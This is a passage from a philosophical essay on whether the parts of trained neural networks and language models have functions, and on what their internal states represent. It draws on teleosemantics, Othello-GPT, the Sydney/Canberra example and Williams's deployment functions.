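The fourth row fits worst, because an organism may eat all the food around it, while a classifier's output affects nothing in training except its own loss. Butlin thinks this difference matters for whether a system has goals, and he attributes goals only to systems trained by reinforcement learning. For a feature to have a function, it is enough that feedback on its effects explains why the feature is there.

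On this account, a network keeps its functions after its weights are frozen. A heart's function doesn't need to be renewed with each beat. Likewise, a classifier's outputs can still be errors years after its last update, even if it gets no feedback on them.

Systems that behave identically can also have different functions if they were trained differently, and a record of their behavior would not show the difference. Butlin describes a network trained by supervised learning to copy the moves of a game-playing system that had learned from reward. If the original system habitually makes a bad move in one position and the copy reproduces it, the move is a mistake for the original, whose weights changed in response to reward, but not for the copy, whose weights were preserved for matching the recorded moves.

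Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), extend the idea to language models. They hold that the function of a particular configuration of weights depends on its role in minimising the loss. Keeping track of the world could then be part of a language model's function, if doing so helps it predict text.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, use functions for a narrower purpose. They imagine SmartCredit, a network that learned from millions of old cases to reproduce human assessors' credit scores. A bank receives its output that a customer called Lucie is high risk. They ask what makes this a claim about Lucie rather than just a mention of a person followed by a mention of a property. They propose that an act counts as making a claim if its function is to produce judgements that guide action.

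Cappelen and Dever consider whether SmartCredit could get such a function from its designers' intentions, from whatever corresponds to survival for an AI system, or from the purposes of people and machine taken together. They don't choose between these sources, but suggest preferring the one that would give interpreters the most knowledge. That is a reasonable way to interpret a machine, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a standard belong to the system, because SmartCredit's function would then depend partly on what its interpreters could learn from it. Training provides a version of the survival option that avoids this problem. A weight's value survives further updates if changing it wouldn't lower the loss, whether or not anyone is interpreting the network.

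### Selection without a population

Mutations are random, whereas each training update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think the difference is irrelevant, because in both cases an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. Their conclusion may be right, but their reasoning would also give a function to water running downhill, which follows a gradient but does not have the function of reaching the valley. Butlin's list handles this case better, because the water has no features that were preserved by feedback on its earlier outputs.

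A more serious difference is that natural selection works on a population of variants, some of which leave more copies than others, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. The panda detector with *w*₂ at 0.08 never competed with another that had *w*₂ at 0.3. Developers do sometimes select among networks, by training several and keeping the one that does best on a test. But that explains why they kept the whole network, and explains little about why any part of it is as it is.

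Justin Garson argued in 2011 for a looser notion of selection, on which items can undergo selection if some last longer than others (differential retention), even if none reproduces. Selection among neural structures in a brain could then give those structures functions.

Goldstein and Levinstein write that weight configurations which reduce error are more likely to be retained. This describes the end of training better than the middle. When a weight reaches the value at which the loss is lowest, its gradient is zero and the update doesn't change it, so it keeps that value because of what it does at that value. But for most of training, nearly every weight changes at nearly every step, and nothing is kept or discarded.

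A better defence appeals to what the gradient measures. In Cappelen and Dever's description of training, the program makes small changes to the weights and checks whether they would have made the error score lower or higher. In practice it calculates the answer without trying each change, so the rival networks are never actually produced. Still, *w*₁ rose to 0.2 *because* a higher value would bring the score nearer the target, and the selected-effects theory needs an explanation of that form. Calling this selection stretches the word, but it is learning from feedback, which on Shea's account is enough to give a part a function.

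Not every weight gets a function in this way. If the detector had a third weight, for a feature that never appeared in the training pictures, that weight's gradient would always be zero and it would keep its initial value. It would persist through training, but not because of anything it did, so a part's persistence doesn't by itself show that it has a function.

It is harder to say what any one part is for. Every weight that training has shaped contributes to lowering the loss, much as every organ contributes to survival and reproduction, but that standard is too general to identify which part has failed. Papineau addresses this problem in biology by breaking the body down into components. The heart's specific function is pumping, not circulating oxygen, because oxygen may fail to circulate when the lungs are at fault. In general, a component's specific function is the most immediate effect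 it is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where the component first appears as a single unit. Anatomists can separate the organs of a body. A network is divided into layers, but the part that detects eye patches, if there is one, may be spread over thousands of weights that also do other things. On Papineau's theory, such a part has a function only if there is a fact about where it begins and ends.

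### Copies and coincidences

The best-known objection to grounding content in history comes from Donald Davidson. In his thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living person. Swampman would walk, talk and answer to the person's name, but none of his parts exist because of what earlier parts of the same kind did. The selected-effects theory therefore implies that pumping isn't his heart's function and that his thoughts aren't about anything.

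Millikan accepts the verdict. She doesn't offer her theory as an analysis of what people ordinarily mean by "function", so a clash with ordinary judgement isn't decisive against it. Teleosemanticists generally hold that an everyday ability to recognise thoughts doesn't make someone an expert on their nature, just as an ability to recognise water doesn't reveal its chemistry. According to Landau and Keren's *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea agrees that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he would acquire it once he had learned from feedback and developed stable patterns of success and failure.

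Whether the parts of a duplicate network have functions depends on how the duplicate came about. Developers run a popular model from many copies of the same file, and these copies differ from Swampman, who came about by chance. Each number in a copy is what it is because of the number in the original, which training put there for its effects. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg trace a biological trait's function through a lineage, in which mechanisms of inheritance connect ancestral and descendent traits. Copying a file is such a mechanism, and an unusually faithful one. A new copy has no record of success, but neither does a newborn's heart, which has its function through its ancestors.

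Suppose a random number generator produced a file of weights identical to a trained network's, which is extremely unlikely but possible. Both networks would call the same cow a horse, but only the trained one would have made an error. On Shea's view, the random network could acquire functions through further training, but not if its developers froze its weights.

This is strange but coherent. A forged banknote may match a real one in every detail and still not be money. A network's history also stays the same no matter who grades its outputs, which is all that the mild reading of ownership requires. The strict reading also requires that the system benefit when its parts work well, as an animal does when its heart pumps well, and a network gains nothing obvious when its loss falls.

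Accidental duplicates of trained networks won't arise in practice, but intermediate cases do. Someone may average the weights of two trained networks or overwrite a few weights by hand. Each weight in an averaged network comes from weights that lowered a loss, but no training process responded to the effects of the combination. It is therefore unclear under the selected-effects theory what the parts of such a network are for, at least until someone trains it further.

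### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

A different objection, from Wu (2026) in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, is that teleosemantics can't explain how a physical system that represents nothing first comes to have states that represent something. Wu grants that natural selection involves no representation. But according to teleosemantics, a state has content only if other parts of the system already use it in the right way, and Wu takes this to mean using it as a guide to what it is about. The theory would then explain which content a state has only in systems that already work with contents. Wu makes the same objection to Shea's account, but says it doesn't count against teleosemantics as an explanation of content in systems that are already organised.

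The objection does not apply to functions themselves. Hearts have functions without representing anything, and a network's parts could likewise malfunction even if none of their states had content.

Papineau also has a reply about content. He agrees that the consumer must interpret the state, but says that interpreting it is just acting in a way that suits some condition, with no further thought involved. A similar description fits a network. Before training, its later layers multiply the numbers they receive from earlier layers by arbitrary weights, which requires no content. Training then adjusts the earlier and later layers together, so the description never has to include a layer that already understands its input.

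Wu would probably not accept this as representation, because Wu requires a genuine representation's failures to count as failures within the system's own organisation, and not merely in the judgement of an outside observer. Selection doesn't meet that requirement. A monkey that looks up at a cloud may never register that the call was false, though on Papineau's account it was. So Wu's objection succeeds if the system itself must apply the standard, but the charge of circularity fails if the standard only has to come from the system's history.

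### Flies or small dark things

A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving, including a black pellet flicked past it. Snapping at the pellet is an error if the state in the frog's visual system means "food", but correct if it means "something small, dark and moving". Jerry Fodor argued that evolution can't determine which of these the state means. If all the flies in the frog's past were small, dark and moving, and nothing else was, then detecting flies was the same as detecting small, dark, moving things.

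Selection does more than Fodor allows to separate the possible meanings of the state that makes a frog snap. Millikan points out that snapping helped frogs survive only when there was food where the tongue landed, and that the food's darkness did not itself nourish them. She concludes that the state means "frog food". Neander reaches the opposite conclusion about toads. She argues that their perceptual states have the function of responding to small, dark, moving objects, partly because vision scientists hold that the brain represents an object's visible features before any invisible ones, such as being nutritious.

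One objection to Millikan's answer is that an infected fly would not have helped the frog either, nor would a healthy fly with a hungry crow nearby, so the content may have to expand to "uninfected food with no crow about". Paul Pietroski raises another objection with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", although a kimu might not recognise a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that the properties a state represents need not be the ones that cause it.

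Part of this dispute may arise because the two sides are judging different components. When the pellet goes by, the detector responds correctly to a small dark moving object, but the prey-catching system fails to catch prey. Both judgments can be correct, just as a heart can pump well in a body whose lungs have failed. This doesn't settle what the detector's state means.

Dretske found a related gap in his own theory. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment that is safely low in oxygen. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into water with enough oxygen to kill them. The magnets have then misrepresented the oxygen level if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske responded by requiring that the creature be able to keep learning new ways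 to detect the same distant thing, so that no fixed list of nearer signs could be what its state indicates. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the creature dies, because it can learn no more. A network stops learning when its developers freeze its weights, so its list is complete from then on.

The panda detector has a sharper form of the frog's problem. If pandas and bamboo appear only together in the training pictures, weights that respond to either one lower the loss, and nothing in the training history favours "panda" over "bamboo". Pictures of one without the other can separate those two, but if the labellers never made a mistake, no picture can separate "panda" from "picture that the labellers called a panda". When they did make a mistake, the loss followed the label. On Millikan's approach, we ask what had to be the case for the weights to lower the loss, and the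 immediate answer is that the output had to match the label.

One can still argue that a panda detector's function is to detect pandas, rather than to predict the label "panda", because people applied most of the training labels only after seeing a panda, and this usually explains the detector's success. The argument is good when labelling mistakes are rare and random, but it weakens as they become systematic. If a classifier learned from pictures of wolves consistently labelled "husky", one can reasonably argue that it is working properly when it labels a wolf "husky".

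## What a language model's internal states are supposed to track

People chose the panda detector's labels by looking at pictures, but a language model's target at each step of pre-training is the next token, a word or piece of a word that somebody wrote. The writer may have been well informed, mistaken, joking or copying from someone else. If training does give some of the model's internal states the function of carrying information, that information could be about the next token, which words tend to occur together, what people believe, or how the world is.

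### Sydney and Canberra

A user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia". The capital is Canberra. Suppose that a particular pattern of activity, which arose as the model processed the question, made "Sydney" likely. Whether this internal state is in error depends on what it is supposed to track:

| What the state is supposed to track | When the state is correct | Is it an error here? |
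|---|---|---|
| The next token | The text continues with "Sydney" | No verdict, because nobody has written the continuation |
| Co-occurrence in text | "Sydney" follows such questions as often as the state indicates | Only if the state has the frequency wrong |
| What people believe | The relevant people think Sydney is the capital | Depends on which people |
| How the world is | Sydney is the capital | Yes |

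During training, the next-token standard determines whether a state succeeds. If the text is a child's quiz sheet and the child wrote "Sydney", a state succeeds if it makes "Sydney" likely. When the model answers a user, there is no such text to match. Requiring the state to match what writers usually put after such a question would be applying the co-occurrence standard instead.

Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, even when the text is wrong. Suppose the text names the capital of Australia 1,000 times, 900 times as "Canberra" and 100 times as "Sydney", and nothing else in the text distinguishes the two groups. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it. A model that assigns 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney" has an average loss of 0.33. A model that assigns 0.99 to "Canberra" and 0.01 to "Sydney"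 seems closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss is 0.47. Pre-training therefore pushes the model towards reproducing writers' mistakes as often as writers make them.

If the software picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, the better predictor will answer "Sydney" one time in ten. That answer is false, but the state that set the probabilities has the frequencies exactly right. Even if another state is supposed to track the real capital, it might correctly indicate Canberra when the random draw produces "Sydney". So a false answer doesn't show that any of the model's internal states misrepresents anything.

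The belief standard is indeterminate until someone specifies which population's beliefs count. Tourists and geography teachers may disagree about the capital, and the people who wrote the training text may disagree with the people who later rated the model's answers.

Different states in one model could also have different functions. For example, a model could predict the child's quiz sheet more easily if one state tracked the actual capital and another tracked how much the writer knows about geography.

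*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a very similar example to argue that models track only language. According to the paper, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, but not that Paris is the capital, because nothing in its training compares the sentence with France. But what a system has access to doesn't settle what its states are about. A frog's eye receives only light, yet on Millikan's theory the frog's state means "food", because snapping was useful for getting food. For a language model, the question is likewise which facts explain why training produced and kept the state.

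### Coconuts, uranium and two conditions

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some states of language models are supposed to track the world. They start from a problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990 about programs that manipulate symbols. Harnad compared such a program to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers, but it seems to face the same problem.

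Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate the worry with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two castaways. It learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies to both castaways itself. The octopus has had no contact with coconuts, so its signal "coconut" seems to be about coconuts only for the castaways who read it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that some of a language model's internal states are about things in the world, whether or not anybody interprets them that way. They do not claim that models understand language. They distinguish this connection to the world from other things that researchers call grounding, such as linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog. That only links one representation to another, and the image would need its own connection to dogs. So adding a camera to a language model doesn't by itself make its internal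 states about the world.

They set two conditions for a state to be about something:

- The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain.
- The state has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.

They argue that language models meet the information condition through the people who wrote the text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have read or heard about it from others. On their view, a model is one more link in such a chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the links: events shape what people do, what people do shapes language, language shapes the training data, and optimisation turns patterns in the data into numerical relations inside the model. Rhee accepts that this may give models a kind of reference, but calls it derivative because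 people's dealings with the world remain its source.

Williams (2025) points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often talk about absent, past or imaginary things. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This matters less for facts that stay true for a long time. If Australia had put its parliament in Albury, the training text would contain far more sentences about Albury as a capital. But the same text also carries information about word frequencies and people's beliefs, so the information condition doesn't single out the world as what the model's internal states are supposed to track, and the selection condition has to do that.

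Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects to the whole approach. A philosophical account of grounding is itself a description in language, and language can produce only concepts about grounding, not the connection between a word and its object. That is true of the account but doesn't count against it, because a description can correctly state what something requires without producing it, as a description of digestion can.

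### What the raters reward

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) treats the difficulty as whether training could give a model a function directed at particular things in the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a language model's immediate function is to predict tokens, which has nothing to do with Australia. They distinguish this from its ultimate functions, which are what the model achieves by predicting tokens, and give two arguments that ultimate functions can involve the world.

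Their more straightforward argument appeals to fine-tuning on human preferences. Developers tell raters to prefer accurate answers, among other things. Suppose raters rank "Canberra" above "Sydney" as the answer to the question about Australia's capital. Fine-tuning then makes answers like "Canberra" more likely. On this account, the states that help produce "Canberra" persist because they carry information about the capital, so carrying that information becomes their function. A state that later leads to "Sydney" has failed to perform that function. A model that often hallucinates can still have states whose function is to track facts, just as a monkey's alarm call can mean "eagle" even if the monkey often gives it when no eagle is there.

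Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict the argument to subjects on which developers emphasised factual accuracy during fine-tuning. If no rater ever saw a question like the one about Australia, fine-tuning may have left the internal state that produces "Sydney" much as it was after pre-training.

They also consider two models with identical weights. One went through pre-training and fine-tuning, while the other, by an extraordinary coincidence, reached the same weights through pre-training alone. The second model has only the functions that pre-training can give. Both could output "Sydney" from the same internal state, but that state might be in error only in the fine-tuned model, which raters had helped to train.

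*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the human beliefs expressed in text and in ratings of outputs. The two positions differ when the raters are wrong. If most raters think Sydney is Australia's capital, "Sydney" earns the higher reward, and training strengthens the states that produce that answer. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly observes that a model can access truths about the world only through the people who supply its data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

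When feedback consists only of ratings, human belief seems at least as good a candidate as the world for what a model's internal states are supposed to track, and a better one where raters share a mistake. Facts about the world can also help to explain the weights, since raters usually prefer "Canberra" because it is the capital, especially if they check an atlas first. But whenever raters believed something false, the reward followed their belief, which is the same problem as with the wolves labelled "husky".

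Other kinds of feedback don't depend on anyone's belief about the answer. When developers reward a model for code that passes tests, a program that crashes gets no reward, even if every engineer who read it expected it to work. People write the tests and may test for the wrong thing, but whether a program passes depends on what it does. In a blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a related point about robots. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series learn from images, language, body positions and movements together. Some of their internal states persist because they help choose actions that bring about particular results in the world. The argument that internal states track human beliefs is much weaker for states with this kind of history, but neither test suites nor robot arms can check what a model says about capitals.

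A model's answers could still be useful if its internal states were supposed to track people's beliefs rather than the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at it, at least where the competence is understanding. For example, a model whose states tracked the beliefs of careful geographers would name the right capital almost every time.

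### The Othello board

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training alone can sometimes select states for tracking the world, because there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. "Canberra is the capital", "the Australian government in Canberra" and "a train from Sydney to the capital" all reflect one fact. A network could memorise such phrases separately, but it can predict them more efficiently if it uses one state for the fact in all of them.

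An economical way of predicting text may still misrepresent the world, as it did when the model that followed writers' mistakes had the lower loss. The argument is therefore most plausible where the text contains few mistakes and strict rules govern what can come next. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2023.

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from written lists of moves, without giving it the rules or any picture of the board. They could then recover the position on the board from the network's internal activity.

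Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network's activity encodes each square from the point of view of the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". They then changed that activity directly. For example, in a standard opening, Black plays d3 and White has three legal replies: c3, c5 and e3. The reply c5 is legal because it traps the black disc on d5 against White's disc on e5. If an experimenter changes the network's state for d5 from "yours" to "mine" without changing the list of moves, and the network uses this state to compute which moves are legal, it should stop predicting c5, which would no longer trap anything. It should also start predicting d2 and f3, which would trap black discs against a white disc on d5.

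When Nanda and colleagues flipped discs in this way, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, so its later layers evidently used the information about the board. This is much better evidence than a successful probe. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that being able to read information off a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it.

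The intervention shows that the state affects the model's predictions, but not whether the state is about the board or about the text. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the position. So in every correctly recorded game, the state meets the standard "track the discs on the board" exactly when it meets the standard "track whatever feature of the list determines which moves can come next."

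Tracking the board and tracking the text would differ on a game that somebody recorded wrongly. Suppose that White played e3 but the scorer wrote c3, so the list implies a position that never occurred. If the network's state matches the list, it represents the text correctly but misrepresents the board. The players would keep responding to the real board, so some of their later moves would look illegal according to the list. A network trained on many records with such errors would predict better if its state shifted to the real position once later moves revealed the error. Finding that shift would be good evidence that pre-training can select for tracking the thing described and not just the description.

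Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most text is much messier than a game record and limit the argument to narrow domains. They add that a prompt can sometimes set a new task for a model whose weights are frozen, and that meeting the task's standard may depend on the world outside the text. Their example is an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then prompted it to produce codes for other names.

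In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) study this kind of learning from the prompt in isolation. They gave Llama-3.2, an open language model from Meta, a series of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. To produce more such numbers, the model had to infer the distribution's mean and spread. They describe the resulting internal states as beliefs. But suppose the distribution's mean is 7 and the numbers in the prompt average 5. A state that indicates 5 is wrong about the distribution but right about the numbers in the prompt. Calling it a belief about the distribution assumes that it is supposed to track the distribution rather than those numbers.

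### Maps of the world and maps of text

Some philosophers explain representation by resemblance instead of correlation. A street plan represents a city partly because the relations between lines on the plan match the relations between streets. Williams asks whether language models contain anything similar. Two sets of things have a structural correspondence if their members can be paired so that a pattern of relations in one set matches a pattern in the other. The relations can differ, as when closeness in a network's activity matches similarity between colours.

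Researchers have found many such correspondences. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models sentences with colour words and compared the resulting activity with a standard chart of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) found that activity along certain dimensions in Llama-2 and Pythia followed the order of historical events, and they found a similar effect for the locations of places.

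Williams warns against concluding that the models represent colours or dates. Structural correspondences are easy to find, because almost any complicated structure matches countless others under some pairing of their parts. A given match may be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with something else that better explains the model's behaviour. For example, writers use "red" and "orange" in similar ways because the colours are similar, so a map of how people use colour words will also look like a map of colours.

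A correspondence makes something a representation only if the system uses it in a way that explains its success at a task. Rats have brain cells that are each most active in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through the connections between these cells to find a short way to a goal. The route is better when the connections match the real layout more closely, so the cells are good candidates for representing places and not merely resembling them.

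Success is harder to define for a language model. If the task is to predict text, a map of word use explains success at least as well as a map of Australia does. Telling which map the model uses requires cases where the two differ. For example, two towns on opposite sides of a closed border may be ten kilometres apart but almost never appear in the same article. If a model's activity placed them close together, and editing that activity changed its answers about distance in the right way, the map of the world would be the better explanation. Williams concludes that there is a serious possibility that models trained on text represent the world, but that correspondences between their internal states and the world don't establish that they do.

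Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident and hold that a model's activations have truth conditions and refer to things in the world. They cite what probes can recover from the activations as evidence that the activations carry the necessary information. That evidence bears on the information condition, but it doesn't show whether the activations represent "Canberra is the capital" or "people write that Canberra is the capital", since a probe that picks out one will usually pick out the other.

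### Misrepresentation or a loose correlation

Suppose a probe reads the correct capital from a model's internal state for 95% of countries. The other 5% may be errors, or they may show that the state represents something other than the capital.

Measuring the correlation between a model's internal states and the world more carefully won't show what those states are supposed to track. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare a person with normal sight and a person who has just put on glasses that flip the image. The second person reaches to the left for a cup on the right, and we would naturally say that her visual system has misrepresented where the cup is. But her brain states carry as much information about the cup's position as the other person's do, since each position still produces a distinct state. They are wrong because of how she uses them to guide her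 hand.

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for saying that part of a language model represents a property. The part's activity must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activity must be capable of misrepresenting the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives similar conditions but appeals to robust behaviour rather than success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, but she is still holding a map of Toronto. This seems right about maps, and it means that systematic failure doesn't rule out representation. Yetman leaves open whether a model's representations are of the world or only of text.

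The Othello network shows how one might find a misrepresentation in practice. Suppose that, late in an unusual game, the probe reads one square as "mine" when the disc there belongs to the opponent. If the network still predicts the right moves, either the probe is wrong or the network isn't using that state. If the network instead predicts illegal moves that would be legal with the disc's colour reversed, its behaviour fits the mistaken board. Changing the state to "yours" should then make the illegal predictions disappear. That result would trace the wrong output to a particular state, which an imperfect correlation alone could not do. The state still counts as faulty only because its function is to track the board, and that function has to come from training.

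Daniel Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal state as something like a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state that marks sentences as true should usually be right. If it marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, it should mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false. It should work the same way for chemistry as for geography, and changing it should change the model's output.

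A state that tracked only how often sentences occur would probably fail the coherence test. For example, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is a common sentence because so many people think it is the capital. But a state that tracked what well-informed people believe would pass all four tests about as well as one that tracked the truth, because well-informed people's beliefs are mostly accurate and coherent.

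The state behind "Sydney" could also be correct in a less obvious way. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that don't match human concepts. In most countries, the capital is also the most prominent city. Suppose a model answers questions about capitals using a state that tracks prominence. The model would be right about France and Japan, but would wrongly give Sydney for Australia, Istanbul for Turkey and Toronto for Canada. An interpretability researcher who found this pattern could say that the state correctly picks out the most prominent city each time, and that the error occurs in the later layers, which use that state to answer a question about capitals.

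On Millikan's theory, by contrast, if training kept the state because it helped later layers name capitals, then the state is supposed to indicate the capital, and it misrepresents Australia. On Neander's approach, it may be supposed to indicate prominence, which is what it responds to. Followers of the two theories would agree about every weight in the network and every answer it gives, but disagree about whether the state is in error.

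## Functions that come from designers and users

Designers and users settle what most artefacts are for. A corkscrew is for pulling corks because somebody designed it to pull them and other people buy it for that purpose. Similarly, if a company deploys a geography chatbot to tell customers what they want to know, such as the capital of Australia, then "Sydney" is the wrong answer, whatever happened in training and however the dispute between Millikan and Neander is resolved.

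A device can fail to do what its designer intended and still have that function. An inventor's flying machine that never leaves the ground is still supposed to fly, even if no earlier machine ever flew. The selected-effects theory has trouble accounting for this function, since no past flight explains why the machine exists.

### Parts that nobody designed

A watchmaker's intentions also extend to the parts of the watch. She fits a spring because she believes it will drive the gears, and if it doesn't, the spring has failed. Nobody has such intentions for the parts of a trained network. No engineer put a state into the network to track capital cities, and engineers usually don't know whether any state does.

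In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), the philosopher Hurshman concludes that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intentions. To give them such functions, engineers would need beliefs about how the components work, which they lack. The chatbot as a whole could still have the function of answering questions. But when it answered "Sydney", no component would have failed at a task that someone intended it to do.

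Interpretability research might supply the missing beliefs, but with an odd result. If a researcher discovered on Tuesday that a state tracks capitals and began to rely on it, the state would acquire a function then, even though the network had worked the same way on Monday.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* replies that intentions can give a component its function indirectly. The programme for the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's summer 2026 meeting in Utrecht lists it as a talk by Iwan Williams, who examined structural correspondences in language models. His PhilPeople page lists nine publications but no full paper of that title, so this account of the argument relies on a short abstract.

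### Roman concrete

Williams starts with the AI system as a whole, which has the system-level deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next token.

Components inherit their functions from the system. If the system has the deployment function G, and a component contributes to G by doing F, then F is the component's deployment function, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

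Williams illustrates this with ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. In 2017, Jackson and colleagues traced its durability to minerals that form plate-like structures and resist fracture. The Romans did not know this. Williams holds that forming those structures was still the minerals' function, because that is how they contributed to the durability the builders wanted.

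The example doesn't cleanly separate Williams's account from the etiological one. Roman builders may have kept their recipe because they saw that harbour walls made with it lasted. If so, the minerals were in later walls partly because of their effects, and the etiological account gives them the same function as Williams does. The accounts differ over the first wall. Williams holds that its minerals already had their function, but the etiological account gives them none because there was no earlier success.

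Lucky accidents are harder for Williams to handle. Suppose a dent in a radio's case happens to press a loose wire into place. The dent contributes to the radio's playing, so by the definition its function is to press the wire, though most people would call this luck. One could exclude the dent by requiring that a part be there *because* of what it contributes, but that would be a condition on the part's history, which Williams wants to do without.

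His account gives quick answers to cases that are awkward for the training-history view. If a random number generator happened to produce a trained classifier's weights and people used the file to name animals, calling a cow a horse would be an error from the first use. The same goes for a network made by averaging two others. And if people use Butlin's copy of a game-playing system to win games, the bad move it reproduces is a mistake after all.

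### What the functions have to explain

Williams sets three requirements for any account of functions that is to explain what the states of AI systems represent:

- **Normativity.** A component that doesn't make its contribution must count as malfunctioning, and not merely as playing a different causal role.
- **Misrepresentation.** A component that has the function of carrying information about something must be able to get it wrong.
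- **Explanatory relevance.** The functions must suit the purposes for which interpretability researchers attribute content to a network's states.

On his account, normativity comes from the whole system, which is supposed to do what people use it for. The systemic theory does not specify which activity of the system counts, but here the users have already chosen it.

The definition has more difficulty explaining how components can malfunction. Taken literally, it gives a component the function F only if the component contributes by doing F. A component that doesn't do F would then lose the function, much as a stopped heart did under Wright's definition. Williams avoids this by referring to a component's *characteristic* contribution. If a state indicates the right capital for nearly every country, it fails to do what it characteristically does when it indicates the wrong capital for one country.

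But the definition doesn't specify how to describe that contribution, so it doesn't determine whether a state that tracks prominent cities has failed when the model answers "Sydney", even though the users' purpose makes that answer wrong.

Williams grants that training history can meet the requirements of normativity and misrepresentation, but he thinks it lacks explanatory relevance. Researchers look for representations in order to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They therefore want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people use the model for now, which may differ from what training stabilised it for. His view fits *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which describes the field's aim as uncovering the causal mechanisms by which networks work. An engineer who wants to know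 why a chatbot gives wrong drug doses has to find the states that affect the doses, however those states arose.

This is a good reason not to let training history determine what counts as a failure, but a weaker reason to think that deployment functions are the ones a network's states really have. The causal mechanism includes no standard of success, so the engineer supplies one, the correct dose, and could do the whole investigation without calling anything a function. Training history is often useful for predicting failures too. Someone who knows that the labellers called some wolves "husky" can predict certain mistakes without looking inside the network.

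### When people want different things

The definition counts designers, deployers and users alike, so a system can have several deployment functions at once, and they can conflict. Suppose a developer builds a chatbot to refuse requests for fraudulent emails, and a fraudster tries to use it to write them. When it refuses, it succeeds by the developer's purpose and fails by the fraudster's. Likewise, the internal state that triggers the refusal serves the developer's purpose but hinders the fraudster's.

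Giving the designer priority would settle this case, but it would make the account much less appealing. A model whose developer meant it only to predict text would not have the function of answering questions, however many people used it for that. Giving users priority also causes a problem, because a single person can use a thing for almost anything. If somebody uses a chatbot to pick lottery numbers, every losing number would be a failure to perform its function. One could require the use to be widespread, or at least reasonable, but there is no such threshold in the abstract.

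A better response is that functions of this kind are always relative to somebody's purpose. The refusal is a success for the developer and a failure for the fraudster, and there is nothing more to discover about whether the chatbot failed. This meets the requirement of determinacy, but it requires saying each time whose purpose is meant.

A network's purpose can also change while the network stays the same. Suppose a zoo uses a frozen classifier to count pandas, and it sometimes answers "panda" to pictures that show only bamboo. These answers are mistakes. If a botanist then bought the classifier and used it to find bamboo, the same answers to the same pictures would be successes. The new standard would apply only to new outputs, so the mistakes the classifier made while the zoo was using it would still be mistakes.

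A deployment function looks very much like an imposed standard. Unlike the standard in the dog show, though, it doesn't change when the graders do. A passing critic who grades the panda counter on its taste in photographs doesn't alter what it is for, because he doesn't design, deploy or use it. To that extent the function satisfies the mild reading of ownership, although it does change when the users change. On the strict reading, it doesn't belong to the classifier at all, any more than pounding in nails belongs to the hammer.

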